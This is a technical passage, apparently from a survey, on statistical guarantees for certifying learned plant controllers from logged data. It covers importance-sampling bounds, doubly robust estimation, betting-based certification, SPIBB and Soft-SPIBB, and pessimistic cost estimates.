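4. Return the candidate if the bound meets the required level. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The search can be as complicated as anyone likes, because its mistakes affect only how often the procedure finds a policy that passes, not the failure probability of the one test that follows. With little data, candidates that looked certain to pass tended to fail. Thomas and colleagues therefore also tried searching only among mixtures of the new policy and the old one, choosing the proportions by cross-validation. On the car problem, this reduced the episodes needed for a proved improvement from 900 to 400.

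Approximate tests needed even less data. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, found improvements with as few as 50 episodes. When Thomas and colleagues tried the methods on 100,000 samples from a distribution with a long upper tail, the exact bound was never wrong, although it was allowed to be wrong 5% of the time, and the bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time. In the car experiments, every method wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases. The exact bound is thus very cautious, but an owner who wants a proof cannot replace it with the bootstrap, which does not guarantee the stated failure probability.

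The guarantee also covers only one run of the procedure. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the chance of at least one false approval in k runs was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. If an engineer repeats the procedure monthly at δ = 0.05, the bound on the chance of approving a bad controller within the year is therefore 60%, though the true chance may be much lower.

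### Adding a model without trusting it

Whole-episode weighting does not use the fact that an action cannot affect earlier costs. Step-wise importance sampling does, multiplying each step's cost only by the action ratios up to that step. If each of the ten decisions can cost at most 0.1, the largest possible weighted total falls from 1,024 to 0.1 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 204.6, and the number of episodes required by Hoeffding's inequality falls from 157 million to about 6.3 million. Step-wise weighting does not help if the cost is known only at the end of the episode, as with the quality of a finished batch.

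A fitted model can reduce the spread further. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the model's prediction and use importance weights only to correct its errors. Let Q̂ be the predicted action value and V̂(s) its average over the actions π would take in state s. Working backwards from the end of the episode, their estimate is

Ĵ_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t · [c_t + γ·Ĵ_(t+1) − Q̂(s_t, a_t)],

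where ρ_t is the action ratio π/β at step t, and Ĵ is zero after the last step.

In the chiller example, suppose a model predicts a cost of 0.25 for an early start, when the true cost is 0.2. An episode with an early start gives an estimate of 0.25 + 2 × (0.2 − 0.25) = 0.15, and one with a late start gives 0.25. These average to the true cost, even though the model is wrong. Plain importance sampling gives 0.4 and 0, which have the same average but are four times as far apart. A worse model would increase the spread without introducing bias, if the action probabilities are correct and the model was fitted to other episodes. The method is called doubly robust because, when the probabilities are also estimated, the estimate approaches the true cost as the sample grows if either the probabilities or the model is correct.

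Jiang and Li then tried both estimators on the car problem, keeping the old policy unless a candidate's approximate lower bound was better. The doubly robust estimator led to much larger improvements, mainly because policies that differed much from the old one could not pass this test under plain importance sampling. When Jiang and Li deliberately supplied bad candidates, the two estimators were about equally safe at 5,000 episodes.

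Even a perfect model cannot remove the horizon problem. Jiang and Li prove a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate that makes no assumption about which histories lead to equivalent states. This minimum includes the variance from the plant's randomness at each step, multiplied by the square of the weight accumulated so far. In the ten-decision example, the average squared weight after all ten decisions is 1,024. If a disturbance after the last decision gives the cost a standard deviation of 0.1, the minimum variance is 1,024 × 0.01 ≈ 10. That is about a tenth of the 102 found above, but about a thousand times the variance in a direct trial.

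### Certification as a bet

Better estimates and tighter inequalities each reduce the number of episodes needed. Wang finds the exact limit of this reduction when the logging policy is known. The certification exponent K* determines both whether a controller can be certified at all and how many episodes the best possible method needs.

Wang treats certification as a game in which a gambler starts with one unit of wealth and bets on each logged episode in turn that the learned controller is better. The bets are designed so that the gambler's wealth does not grow on average on any plant where the controller is no better than the operators. On such a plant, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of wealth ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ, so reaching 20 certifies the controller at δ = 0.05. The engineer can check after every episode and stop as soon as wealth reaches the threshold, without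 the penalty for repeated testing.

Two kinds of bet satisfy this condition. The first is a stake on X = (W − 1)(1 − C), whose average is the saving J(β) − J(π). The second is a fair bet on the operators' next action, at odds set by β. It earns nothing on average on any plant, but it can offset losses on the first kind and so allows a larger stake on X.

In the chiller example, X is 0.8 after an early start and −0.6 after a late one. With a stake on X alone, the best constant bet increases wealth by only about 1% per episode, and wealth takes about 290 episodes to reach 20. The best combination stakes 5/3 on X and bets one unit against an early start. It multiplies wealth by

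- (5/3)(1 − C) after an early start, which is 4/3 when C = 0.2;
- 2 − (5/3)(1 − C) after a late start, which is exactly 1 when C = 0.4.

Wealth passes 20 at the eleventh early start, after about 22 episodes. The contrast is unusually large because the costs in this example never vary. A single early start with the maximum cost of 1 would reduce the gambler's wealth to zero.

### What K* measures

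K* measures how easily logged episodes distinguish the true plant from the most similar plant on which the controller is no better. It is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of logged episodes to the distribution on any such plant, with β unchanged. This divergence is the average amount by which one episode raises the log odds in favour of the true plant.

For the chiller, the closest rival is a plant on which a quarter of early starts cost 1 and the rest cost 0.2. An early start then costs 0.4 on average, no better than a late one. Half the episodes have an early start, and each of those has a 75% chance of costing the normal 0.2 on the rival plant, so K* = −½ ln 0.75 ≈ 0.144.

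The lower bound follows from one inequality. If a certification rule stops after E[τ] episodes on average on the true plant, it also stops on the rival with probability at least exp(−E[τ]·K*). That probability must not exceed δ, so

E[τ] ≥ ln(1/δ) / K*.

For the chiller at δ = 0.05, this gives 20.8 episodes, just under the 22 that the gambler needs. Wang also proves that a practical version that learns its bets from earlier episodes approaches the lower bound as δ shrinks.

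Coverage divides problems into three regimes. If K* is zero, no sound rule can certify the controller with probability above δ, however long the logs are. This happens when the controller is no better than the operators, or when it might be no better because of unlogged actions. If K* is positive and finite, the formula gives the necessary number of episodes. If K* is infinite, the known range of outcomes already excludes any plant on which the controller fails to improve. An example is a controller that differs from the operators only in omitting an action that can add cost but never reduce it. Some bet then never loses, so a single win proves the improvement, and the expected wait for that win does not depend on δ.

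Changing the estimator cannot change K*. Step-wise weights and doubly robust corrections differ from X only by fair bets on the logged actions, which average to zero on every plant and so cannot rule out any rival plant. A better estimator can bring a method closer to the limit, but only new data or extra assumptions can move it. In one of Wang's tasks, assuming that three intermediate actions had no effect raised the exponent about 13-fold, but on a plant where that assumption was false, the faster method in every run approved a controller that was no better.

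### How close the practical method comes

Wang tested the method at δ = 0.001 on tasks that require memory, on random problems and on Tiger, a standard puzzle in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. The median stopping time was 1.13–1.64 times the lower bound. On Tiger with three decisions, the lower bound was 190 episodes, the new method took 215 and a gambler who bet on X alone took about 876. Across the Tiger problems with up to five decisions, the best existing betting methods, which summarise each episode in a single number, took 2.8–4.1 times as many episodes as the new one. Clipped bounds in the style of Thomas and colleagues did much worse. They sometimes failed to certify at all, and on one random problem they took 65,536 episodes, compared with 3,647 for the new method. On a few small random problems, a doubly robust bet was up to 18% faster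 than the new method.

These gains depend on knowing β. In one memory task, a version that estimated the best bets without the known action probabilities took a median of 6,555 episodes. Using those probabilities reduced the median to 440, compared with a lower bound of 334.

K* also gives a limit for the ten-decision example. Suppose the cost is settled at the end of each run and the controller would reduce it from 0.30 to 0.20. If A is the event that the controller could have produced all the logged actions, Wang's coverage ceiling in terms of savings is

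K* ≤ P(A) · ln[(1 − J(π) − r) / (1 − J(β) − r)],

where r is the part of the operators' average saving that comes from episodes in A. With P(A) = 1/1,024 this gives K* ≤ 0.00013, so even the best possible method needs at least 23,000 episodes at δ = 0.05. That is far fewer than 157 million, but at one run a day it is still 63 years.

### Operators who remember

Operators' next action often depends on what they did earlier, and the historian may not record everything that matters. The logs may then not be useful even if every relevant condition is visited frequently. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) proves this with a small example. A hidden condition has two possible values, the first action affects it in an unknown way, and the final cost depends on it. The logging policy often resets the condition, but the policy under evaluation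 never does.

Suppose operators regularly flush a filter that a learned controller would leave alone. Once they flush it, the rest of the run contains no information about how the unflushed filter would have behaved. Only runs without any flush are informative, and in Jajoo's example their share falls by a third with each extra decision. The best possible method needs 43 runs of 4 decisions, or 143,982 runs of 24, to estimate the untried policy's value to within 1/8 with 90% confidence, even though every action always has a probability of at least 1/6. Seven runs of the new policy itself would be enough.

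*Revealing After Overwriting* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the requirement grows even faster, as 4^(H−1), and examines the remedy of measuring the hidden condition before a reset erases it. If the sensor has an unknown bias, these early readings alone do not help enough. Adding readings after resets, when the distribution of the condition is known, calibrates the sensor. With a fixed average number of both kinds of reading per episode, the number of episodes needed no longer grows with the length of the run. For a plant, this suggests that a well-placed extra measurement could help more than many more years of the same records.

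### Few, long and repetitive runs

A plant that starts up 20 times a year has 200 logged start-ups after ten years. Suppose a controller reduces the cost from 0.30 to 0.20. Wang's ceiling implies that certifying this improvement at δ = 0.05 takes more than 200 episodes on average, unless the operators made every decision as the controller would have in about one run in ten. That requires 79% agreement at each decision if a start-up has ten decisions, and 99.2% if it has 288.

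Repetitive operation helps only where the controller agrees with it. If the operators nearly always take one action and the controller does too, the weight stays near 1. But if the controller chooses an action that the operators take 1% of the time, one such decision gives a weight of 100 and two give 10,000. The logs therefore contain the least information about the decisions where the controller might save money. If a deterministic rule-based controller produced the logs, reweighting can't evaluate a learned controller that departs from its rules, because the logs don't contain the actions that the learned controller would take instead.

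One way to reduce the number of episodes needed is to propose a smaller change. Suppose the learned controller makes each of the ten decisions with probability 0.1 and the old policy makes it otherwise. If the operators would have agreed with the controller half the time, each action ratio is either 1.1 or 0.9, and the largest weight is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 instead of 1,024. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 755 episodes are then enough for a margin of 0.1. But the mixture might save only a tenth as much as the full controller, perhaps 0.01 instead of 0.10, and a margin of 0.01 takes 75,500 episodes. That is far fewer than the 157 million for the full controller, but still more than most plants can collect.

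Wang's best method also has to go through every possible course of an episode, which is practical only when there are no more than a few thousand. A version that needs less computation handles longer episodes. On a task with 40 intermediate steps and a true advantage of 0.05, it took a median of 8,045 episodes to certify the policy at δ = 0.001. When the advantage was 0.02, the median was about 55,000, and in 40% of runs the policy was still uncertified after 65,536 episodes.

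The product of weights appears because the method treats every history as unique. If the Markov assumption holds, an estimator can pool data from different histories that reach the same state. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) reweights how often each state occurs instead of whole episodes. Its error bound contains the action ratio of a single step and grows polynomially with the horizon, whereas the variance of whole-episode weighting can grow exponentially. The hidden filter condition would violate the Markov assumption, and the method also needs states to recur often enough to estimate their frequencies.

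## Bounds from counting visits and bounding the plant model

The Markov assumption also lets an engineer use the logs to estimate how the plant responds to each action in each state, and to work out how wrong that estimate could be. The engineer can then look for a controller that does well on every plant model within that margin of error. The amount of data needed grows with the number of states and actions, and the proofs require far more records than any plant has.

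### An uncertainty set from visit counts

Suppose engineers divide a plant's measurements into 25 states and allow 4 actions, which makes 100 state–action pairs. For each pair, they count the visits, which are the logged rows in which the plant was in state s and the operators took action a. This count is N(s, a). The fraction of those visits that led to state s′ estimates the transition probability. The estimates for all the pairs form a model on which a computer can calculate the cost of any policy.

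Petrik and colleagues measure the error for one pair by adding up the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of every next state. The sum is 0 for a perfect estimate and can never exceed 2. If the visits are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the sum for every pair is at most

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln( |S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The uncertainty set contains every plant that stays within e(s, a) of the estimated model for all pairs.

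The factor 2^|S| appears because the sum of differences is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. With 25 states there are about 34 million groups, and the formula has to allow for a chance error in each group for each of the 100 pairs. At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is 24.9. A pair with 12 visits or fewer has a limit above 2, the largest possible sum, so the logs rule out no transition probabilities for that pair. The limit is 0.71 with 100 visits and 0.07 with 10,000.

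### Why the best guarantee is hard to compute

Given an uncertainty set, Petrik and colleagues look for the controller π that minimises

max over plants M in the set of [ J_M(π) − J_M(β) ].

This quantity is the robust baseline regret. The behaviour policy β scores 0, so the minimum is never above 0. A negative minimum is a guaranteed saving, such as the 5 a day in the condenser-tube example.

The problem is NP-hard, even when π is fixed and only the worst plant must be found. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve a large class of well-known problems for which no such algorithm has been found. The difficulty is that the worst plant must make J(π) high and J(β) low at the same time. The two controllers pass through some of the same uncertain transitions, so a change that raises J(π) may also raise J(β), and a computer cannot settle the choices one state at a time. It could do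 so efficiently if the aim were only to maximise J(π), by working through the states and shifting probability towards the next states with the highest cost.

The proof uses Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes it true. Petrik and colleagues construct a plant in which choosing the uncertain transitions amounts to choosing the truth values, and the gap between the two controllers' costs reaches its extreme only if those values satisfy the formula. An efficient method for finding the worst plant would therefore solve satisfiability efficiently too.

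The difficulty disappears if the engineer knows exactly how the plant responds to β's own actions. J(β) is then the same on every plant in the set, so the engineer only has to minimise the worst-case cost of π, which takes polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes this knowledge, on the grounds that the logs usually contain plenty of data about β's actions. It did best in most of their tests on a simulated battery used to buy and sell electricity, but it has no proof. Laroche and colleagues object that if β takes every action at least occasionally, the assumption removes all the uncertainty and the algorithm treats the model as exact.

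Petrik and colleagues also give a simpler method that does have a proof. It adds a penalty of γ·c_max/(1 − γ) · e(s, a) to the cost of each step, where c_max is the largest possible cost of a step. The penalised total is an upper bound on the true cost. With γ = 0.95, c_max = 1 and 10,000 visits to a pair, the penalty is 19 × 0.07 ≈ 1.3, which is more than the step itself can cost.

### Copying the operators where data are thin

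In safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), Laroche and colleagues avoid the hard optimisation by limiting which controllers they consider.

1. Count the visits to every state–action pair and estimate the model.
2. Choose a threshold m and mark every pair with fewer than m visits.
3. Give each marked action the same probability that β gives it.
4. In each state, put the rest of β's probability on the unmarked action with the lowest estimated action value Q.
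5. Recalculate Q for the new policy on the estimated model, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

The following SPIBB example is restated as a choice of chilled-water set-points. In a certain state, operators choose 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5 °C with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%. The estimated costs are 104, 103, 102 and 101, respectively, but only 6.5 and 7 °C have enough visits. SPIBB therefore leaves 6 °C at 10% and 7.5 °C at 20%, even though they have the highest and lowest estimated costs. It moves the remaining 70% to 7 °C, which has a lower estimated cost than 6.5 °C.

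A variant lets the controller take marked actions less often than β but not more often. In the example, the controller never chooses 6 °C and chooses 7 °C 80% of the time. Laroche and colleagues found that the variant usually performed better, but their proof does not cover it.

Both versions need β's action probabilities, which have to be estimated for human operators. If a deterministic rule-based controller produced the logs, SPIBB returns that controller unchanged, because every other action has no visits.

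### The theorem and its proof

For SPIBB's controller π, with probability at least 1 − δ, J(π) ≤ J(β) + ζ, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/m) · ln( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ Ĵ(β) − Ĵ(π) ].

V bounds the absolute value of the total discounted cost, and Ĵ is the expected cost on the estimated model. The bracket is therefore the saving that the model predicts, which is never negative because β is one of the policies that SPIBB considers. If this predicted saving is large enough, ζ becomes negative and the theorem proves a real saving. The logarithm belongs inside the square root, as in Laroche and colleagues' appendix and the restatement in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022). Laroche and colleagues' main text prints it outside.

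The proof treats the copied actions as part of the plant. Both policies give marked actions the same probabilities, so everything between one free choice and the next acts like a single long transition. The remaining choices involve only pairs with at least m visits. The proof also requires that β produced the logs, because otherwise they would not contain fair samples of these long transitions. In the steps below, ε is the square root in the formula.

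1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated costs and transitions at every free choice are within ε of the truth, with errors in cost measured relative to the largest possible cost.
2. At each step, the error in the cost and the error in the transition can each add up to εV. Over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, the estimated total for any allowed policy is wrong by at most 2εV/(1 − γ).
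3. The estimates for π and β may err in opposite directions, so the estimated difference between them is wrong by at most 4εV/(1 − γ).
4. Subtracting the predicted saving gives ζ.

### 1,560 years of records

Laroche and colleagues also give a condition, derived from Petrik and colleagues' work, under which an engineer could trust the estimated model everywhere and dispense with copying. If every pair has at least

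m = ( 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) · ln( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ )

visits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cheapest policy on the model costs at most ζ more than the true optimum, and so at most ζ more than β.

With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the fraction is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6, so m is about 8.2 million. The 100 state-action pairs therefore need about 820 million records, even if the operators visit every pair equally often. At one record a minute, collecting them would take about 1,560 years. With γ = 0.99 and V unchanged, it would take 25 times as long.

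SPIBB does not need every pair to reach its threshold, but its theorem has a larger constant. For a slack of 0.1 before counting any predicted saving, m has to be four times as large, about 32.8 million. Laroche and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the factor of 2 in the second step of the proof is unnecessary. Removing it would bring the threshold back to 8.2 million. An action that operators took every minute in the same state would reach the 32.8 million threshold after 62 years. Until then, SPIBB would keep copying the operators, safely but without any saving.

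### What thresholds of 5 to 20 can show

These dimensions come from Laroche and colleagues' first test, a five-by-five grid in which an agent must reach the opposite corner but moves in the intended direction only 75% of the time. Their experiments used thresholds of about 5 to 20 visits instead of millions. At m = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term of the theorem's slack is about 128. Scores in this problem lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not rule out any possible score.

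The algorithm nevertheless worked well in Laroche and colleagues' 100,000 repetitions. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe even when measured by the 1%-CVaR, and it came close to the optimum on large datasets. Unrestricted optimisation on the estimated model produced catastrophic policies fairly often, sometimes even from very large datasets, because some actions that β rarely took appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB with a low threshold did slightly worse than β in the worst runs on datasets of ten episodes.

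On random problems with 50 states and a nearly optimal β, Laroche and colleagues judged only the two SPIBB versions to be safe. They say the theorem predicts the remaining loss in the worst runs, but at the threshold of 10 they used for these problems, the theorem would be consistent with any loss.

They also tried a neural-network version, which no theorem covers, on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds. It replaced visit counts with a measure of how many logged states were nearby. With thresholds of 8 or more, it improved on β even in the worst 10% of runs, while the ordinary algorithm did worse than β on average.

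These experiments are good evidence that copying the operators where data are thin protects against selecting underestimated costs, but they do not give a failure probability for a particular plant. Laroche and colleagues could see which thresholds worked because they knew every policy's true performance and could draw as many datasets as they liked. A plant owner has one dataset and does not know the controller's true cost. Being unable to check settings in this way matters even more for a competing method in the same tests, which adds a cost penalty for rarely logged actions. That method did very well on average with a penalty constant of 0.003. At 0.002 or below it behaved like the unprotected optimiser, and at 0.004 or above it stayed in familiar parts of the grid and did not head for the goal.

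### A softer rule and a broken proof

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt, since an action with m − 1 visits stays fixed while one with m visits is completely free. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, allows any change to β that satisfies, in every state,

Σ over actions a of e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − β(a | s)| ≤ ε,

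where ε is now a budget chosen by the engineer and e(s, a) is an error limit that shrinks with the square root of the visits. Suppose one set-point has 10,000 visits and an error limit of 0.04, another has 100 visits and a limit of 0.4, and the budget is 0.05. The controller can then move about 11% of its choices from the first to the second. Between two set-points with 10,000 visits each, it could move about 60%.

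Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety theorems. The first applies only if, according to the estimated model, the new policy's actions are at least as good on average as β's in every state. Their full algorithms do not enforce this, so they relied on the second theorem, which assumes that uncertainty cannot grow too fast from one step to the next. Specifically, the average error limit at the next state and action must be at most κ times the present one, for some constant κ < 1/γ.

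Scholl and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail for any discount factor γ. Their example has one starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the logs contain N visits to the start, they also contain N visits to the final states in total. When these are split evenly, each final state's error limit is √n times as large as the limit at the start, and an uneven split makes the average larger still. The assumption therefore fails whenever √n exceeds 1/γ, so two final states are enough for any γ above 0.71. On the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held for every pair.

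The example invalidates the proof but does not show an unsafe controller, because with only one action available, every policy is identical to β. Soft-SPIBB had performed well in earlier experiments, and it did so again in Scholl and colleagues' experiments. But it lost its guarantee, which at least two later works had repeated.

The repair goes back to the first theorem. Scholl and colleagues add the missing requirement to the algorithm, so that in every state the new policy's actions must look at least as good on average as β's. They also change how to estimate Q^β. The original proof applied Hoeffding's inequality to a value calculated from the fitted model, and they knew of no way to justify that, since the inequality concerns averages of independent samples. They use the average of the total costs that actually followed each logged visit. For the repaired method, with probability at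 least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≤ J(β) + ε·G / (1 − γ),

where G is a limit on the absolute size of the total discounted cost in any single run.

The difference J(π) − J(β) equals the sum, over the states that π visits, of the difference between the two policies' average Q^β in each state. π's estimated average is no higher than β's, so only errors in the estimates can make the difference positive. The budget limits the effect of these errors to εG at each step, and the discounted number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), so J(π) − J(β) is at most εG/(1 − γ). The proof requires the totals used for each state-action pair to be independent, but totals counted from successive readings are not, because they share most of the same future costs.

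### How much data makes the bound useful

Scholl and colleagues then tested whether the repaired guarantee is useful in practice. When they tuned their methods only for performance, the best settings for the repaired method included δ = 1, which allows the bound to fail every time. They therefore ran a separate experiment with settings that made the guarantee meaningful.

The test problem, Wet Chicken, has 25 states and 5 actions. A boat scores more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but if it goes over the edge it starts again upstream. Many plants have a similar trade-off, with the cheapest operation close to a limit. Scores are rewards, so higher is better, and totals lie between 0 and 80. The best policy scores 43.1, and acting at random scores 20.7. The logs came from a simple hand-written policy that acted randomly a fifth of the time and scored 29.5. Scholl and colleagues asked for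 a guarantee that the learned policy would score no more than 8 below that, or at least 21.5, which is only 0.8 above the score for acting at random.

For ordinary SPIBB, the formula for this modest guarantee requires about 2.07 million visits per pair at δ = 0.05. They reported 1,832,114, which corresponds to δ = 0.95. With either number, SPIBB would have returned the old policy unchanged, so they left it out. They tested the repaired method with two kinds of error limit, one based on Hoeffding's inequality and one that also uses the variance of the logged totals. They also tested DUIPI, an older method that estimates the variance of each action value and avoids uncertain actions. The table shows the average score in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs and the score that each method guaranteed or calculated as its lower bound.

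| Logged steps | Repaired method, Hoeffding | Repaired method, variance | Guarantee for both | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

The repaired method's guarantee stays at 21.5 because it depends only on the chosen budget. With more data, the controller can change more within that budget, but the method never guarantees that it beats the old policy. Halving the budget raises the guarantee to 25.5 but makes the improvement smaller. With the halved budget, the variance-based version scored 33.2 after a million steps instead of 35.4.

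DUIPI's results look much more useful. With 500,000 steps, about a year of one-minute records, its bound is well above the old policy's score. But it assumes that errors in the action values follow a normal distribution, ignores correlations between them, and approximates how the errors spread from state to state. Its bounds held in every run of this test, as did the other bounds. The approximations might be worse on a different plant, and no theorem limits how much worse they could be.

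### Tighter counting

The millions of visits come partly from loose inequalities, which statisticians can improve. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, derived stronger bounds for SPIBB. They rewrite the model so that each transition has only two possible outcomes, and estimating a transition becomes like estimating the bias of a coin. The factor 2^|S| then disappears from the logarithm. As Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, restate the result, a sufficient threshold is

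m = ( 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) · ln( 8|S|²|A|² / δ ).

Their text prints ζ where it should have ζ². For the example with 25 states, the corrected formula requires 18.3 million visits per state-action pair, compared with 32.8 million in the original SPIBB theorem. A sharper version, which uses exact quantiles of a beta distribution, requires about 13.3 million, 60% fewer than the original theorem. The total is still more than a billion records.

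The gain is much larger for bigger models. If engineers describe a plant by five measurements with five ranges each, the model has 3,125 states. With four actions, the old logarithm is about 2,180 and the new one is 24, so the new bound requires about 90 times fewer visits per state-action pair. It still requires about 31 million visits to each of the 12,500 pairs.

### Sharing data between states

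Counting visits from several states together also helps reach the threshold sooner. In Petrik and colleagues' battery problem, the physics of charging is well understood and only the electricity price is uncertain, so they had to estimate transitions between 10 price levels instead of for 1,000 state–action pairs.

Engelen and colleagues generalise this idea. Their method requires knowing which transitions have the same probabilities, but not what those probabilities are. For example, a pump might fail to start equally often at every building load. If 20 states have 400 attempted starts each, the method treats them as 8,000 visits to a single state-action pair. The SPIBB proof still applies if the probabilities are the same. If the pump fails more often at high load, however, the pooled estimate is wrong for individual states, and more data will not correct it.

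Before looking at any data, they also remove actions whose lowest possible cost exceeds the highest possible cost of some alternative, because no optimal policy uses them. They ran each method 1,024 times on each test problem. Pooling reduced the data required by a factor of more than 100 on a grid problem and on a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, and removing actions reduced it by a factor of up to 100 on two other problems. A more thorough search for removable actions was impractical, because one solver took six hours to show that a single action had to be kept, and another had not finished after twelve.

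A hundredfold saving would reduce 1,560 years to about 16. The experiments do not show that a proof could need so little data, though, because they again used small thresholds. In rock-paper-scissors, a threshold of 200 visits gives an allowed loss of 41.36 at δ = 0.05. A game has 20 rounds, each worth between −1 and +1, so the best and worst possible totals differ by 40. At 1,000 visits the allowed loss is 19.09, nearly half that range. Engelen and colleagues observe that every loss in their tests stayed within the allowed amount, but at 200 visits no loss could have exceeded it. In the worst runs, losses were larger with pooling than without it, because one unlucky estimate affected many states at once. Raising the threshold to 1,000 suppressed this effect and kept the savings in data.

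### Linear plants

All these methods need a finite list of states, but most plant measurements are continuous. Splitting each of the 50 measurements in Luo and colleagues' chiller plants into just two ranges would create about 10¹⁵ states. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes the classical guarantees as unsuitable for continuous or high-dimensional problems because they depend on exhaustive coverage of states and actions. Its alternative limits how far each update can change the action probabilities, but it collects new data after each update, which is impossible with logs alone.

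If a plant responds roughly linearly, an engineer can describe it with a few numbers instead of a large table. Wang, Zhang and Mattsson, in *Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines*, apply baseline regret to such plants. They first estimate the impulse response, which is how the output changes over the following steps after a brief push on the input. The fit also shows how uncertain each number is. They then draw a finite sample of plausible plants and choose the controller C that minimises the largest value of

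J(C, G) − J(C_b, G)

over the sampled plants G, where C_b is the existing controller. The cost J measures how far the controlled plant's behaviour differs from a response that the engineer has specified. With a finite list of plants and a cost of this kind, the problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently and the NP-hardness of the general problem does not arise.

In the numerical example, the controller multiplies the error by a constant gain, and the best gain for the true plant is 0.5. Minimising the worst-case cost alone gave a very cautious gain of about 0.13. Minimising the regret relative to the existing controller gave 0.25. With more data, both gains moved closer to 0.5.

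The guarantee takes one line to prove. If the true plant G° belongs to the set and Ĉ is the chosen controller, then

J(Ĉ, G°) − J(C_b, G°) ≤ max over G of [ J(Ĉ, G) − J(C_b, G) ] ≤ max over G of [ J(C_b, G) − J(C_b, G) ] = 0.

The second inequality holds because Ĉ minimises the largest difference and C_b was one of the options. However, a finite random sample will almost never contain the true plant exactly, so the proof applies to the ideal problem but not quite to the one the computer solves. Wang and colleagues also found that their samples did not represent the true plant well enough, possibly because the fit understated the uncertainty. They added the assumption that the impulse response is smooth and dies away, which brought the gain closer to 0.5, especially when the uncertainty was large. The chosen gain also depends on the existing controller, and it rose above 0.5 when they started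 from a more aggressive one.

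## Bounds for continuous plants from pessimistic cost estimates

A reactor's temperature, concentrations and flows are continuous, so the plant never returns to exactly the same state, and a table counting visits to each state would contain only zeros and ones. An engineer can instead fit a function that predicts the cost of an action from similar logged situations, and estimate the error of each prediction. If those error estimates are right, a short proof bounds how much worse a controller built on them can perform than past operation. The first step of the proof is to relate single decisions to the cost of a whole run.

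### The performance-difference lemma

Suppose the learned controller takes one action a in state s and then hands the plant back to the operators. The extra expected cost of that single intervention is Q^β(s, a) − V^β(s), which is negative if the action saves something. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the difference between two policies is a sum of such one-step differences. In terms of cost,

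J(π) − J(β) = (1 / (1 − γ)) · E[ Q^β(s, π(s)) − V^β(s) ],

where E averages over the states that π visits, and the state at step t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t. The proof follows a run under π through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.

1. By the definition of Q^β, the one-step difference at step t is the average of c_t + γV^β(s_(t+1)) − V^β(s_t).
2. Multiply this by γ^t and add up all the steps. Each term γ^(t+1)V^β(s_(t+1)) cancels with the same term, with a minus sign, from the next step.
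3. Only c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … − V^β(s₀) is left, and its average is J(π) − J(β).

For example, if every action of the learned controller saves 2 kWh compared with past practice and γ = 0.99, the lemma gives a total saving of 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 kWh.

We can estimate Q^β from the logs because it describes what happens when past practice continues. But the average is over states that π visits, and π has never run. Kakade and Langford point out the same kind of mismatch, where one-step differences can be small in the states the current policy visits and large in those a better policy would visit.

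### Adding a margin for error

Pessimism protects against underestimated costs by adding a margin to each estimate. In the earlier example of ten set-points, choosing the lowest estimate nearly always replaced the familiar set-point, which used 100 kWh, with one that used 105. If the controller adds three standard deviations, or 30 kWh, to each uncertain estimate, it chooses an unfamiliar set-point only if the original estimate is below 70 kWh. The chance that any of the nine estimates is that low is about 0.2%.

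The margin also makes the controller miss real savings. If one of the nine actually used 80 kWh, the controller would still pass it over about five times in six. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism as the reverse of the usual strategy in online learning, where a program favours uncertain actions to learn what they do. The paper accepts the missed savings as a consequence of having no chance to experiment.

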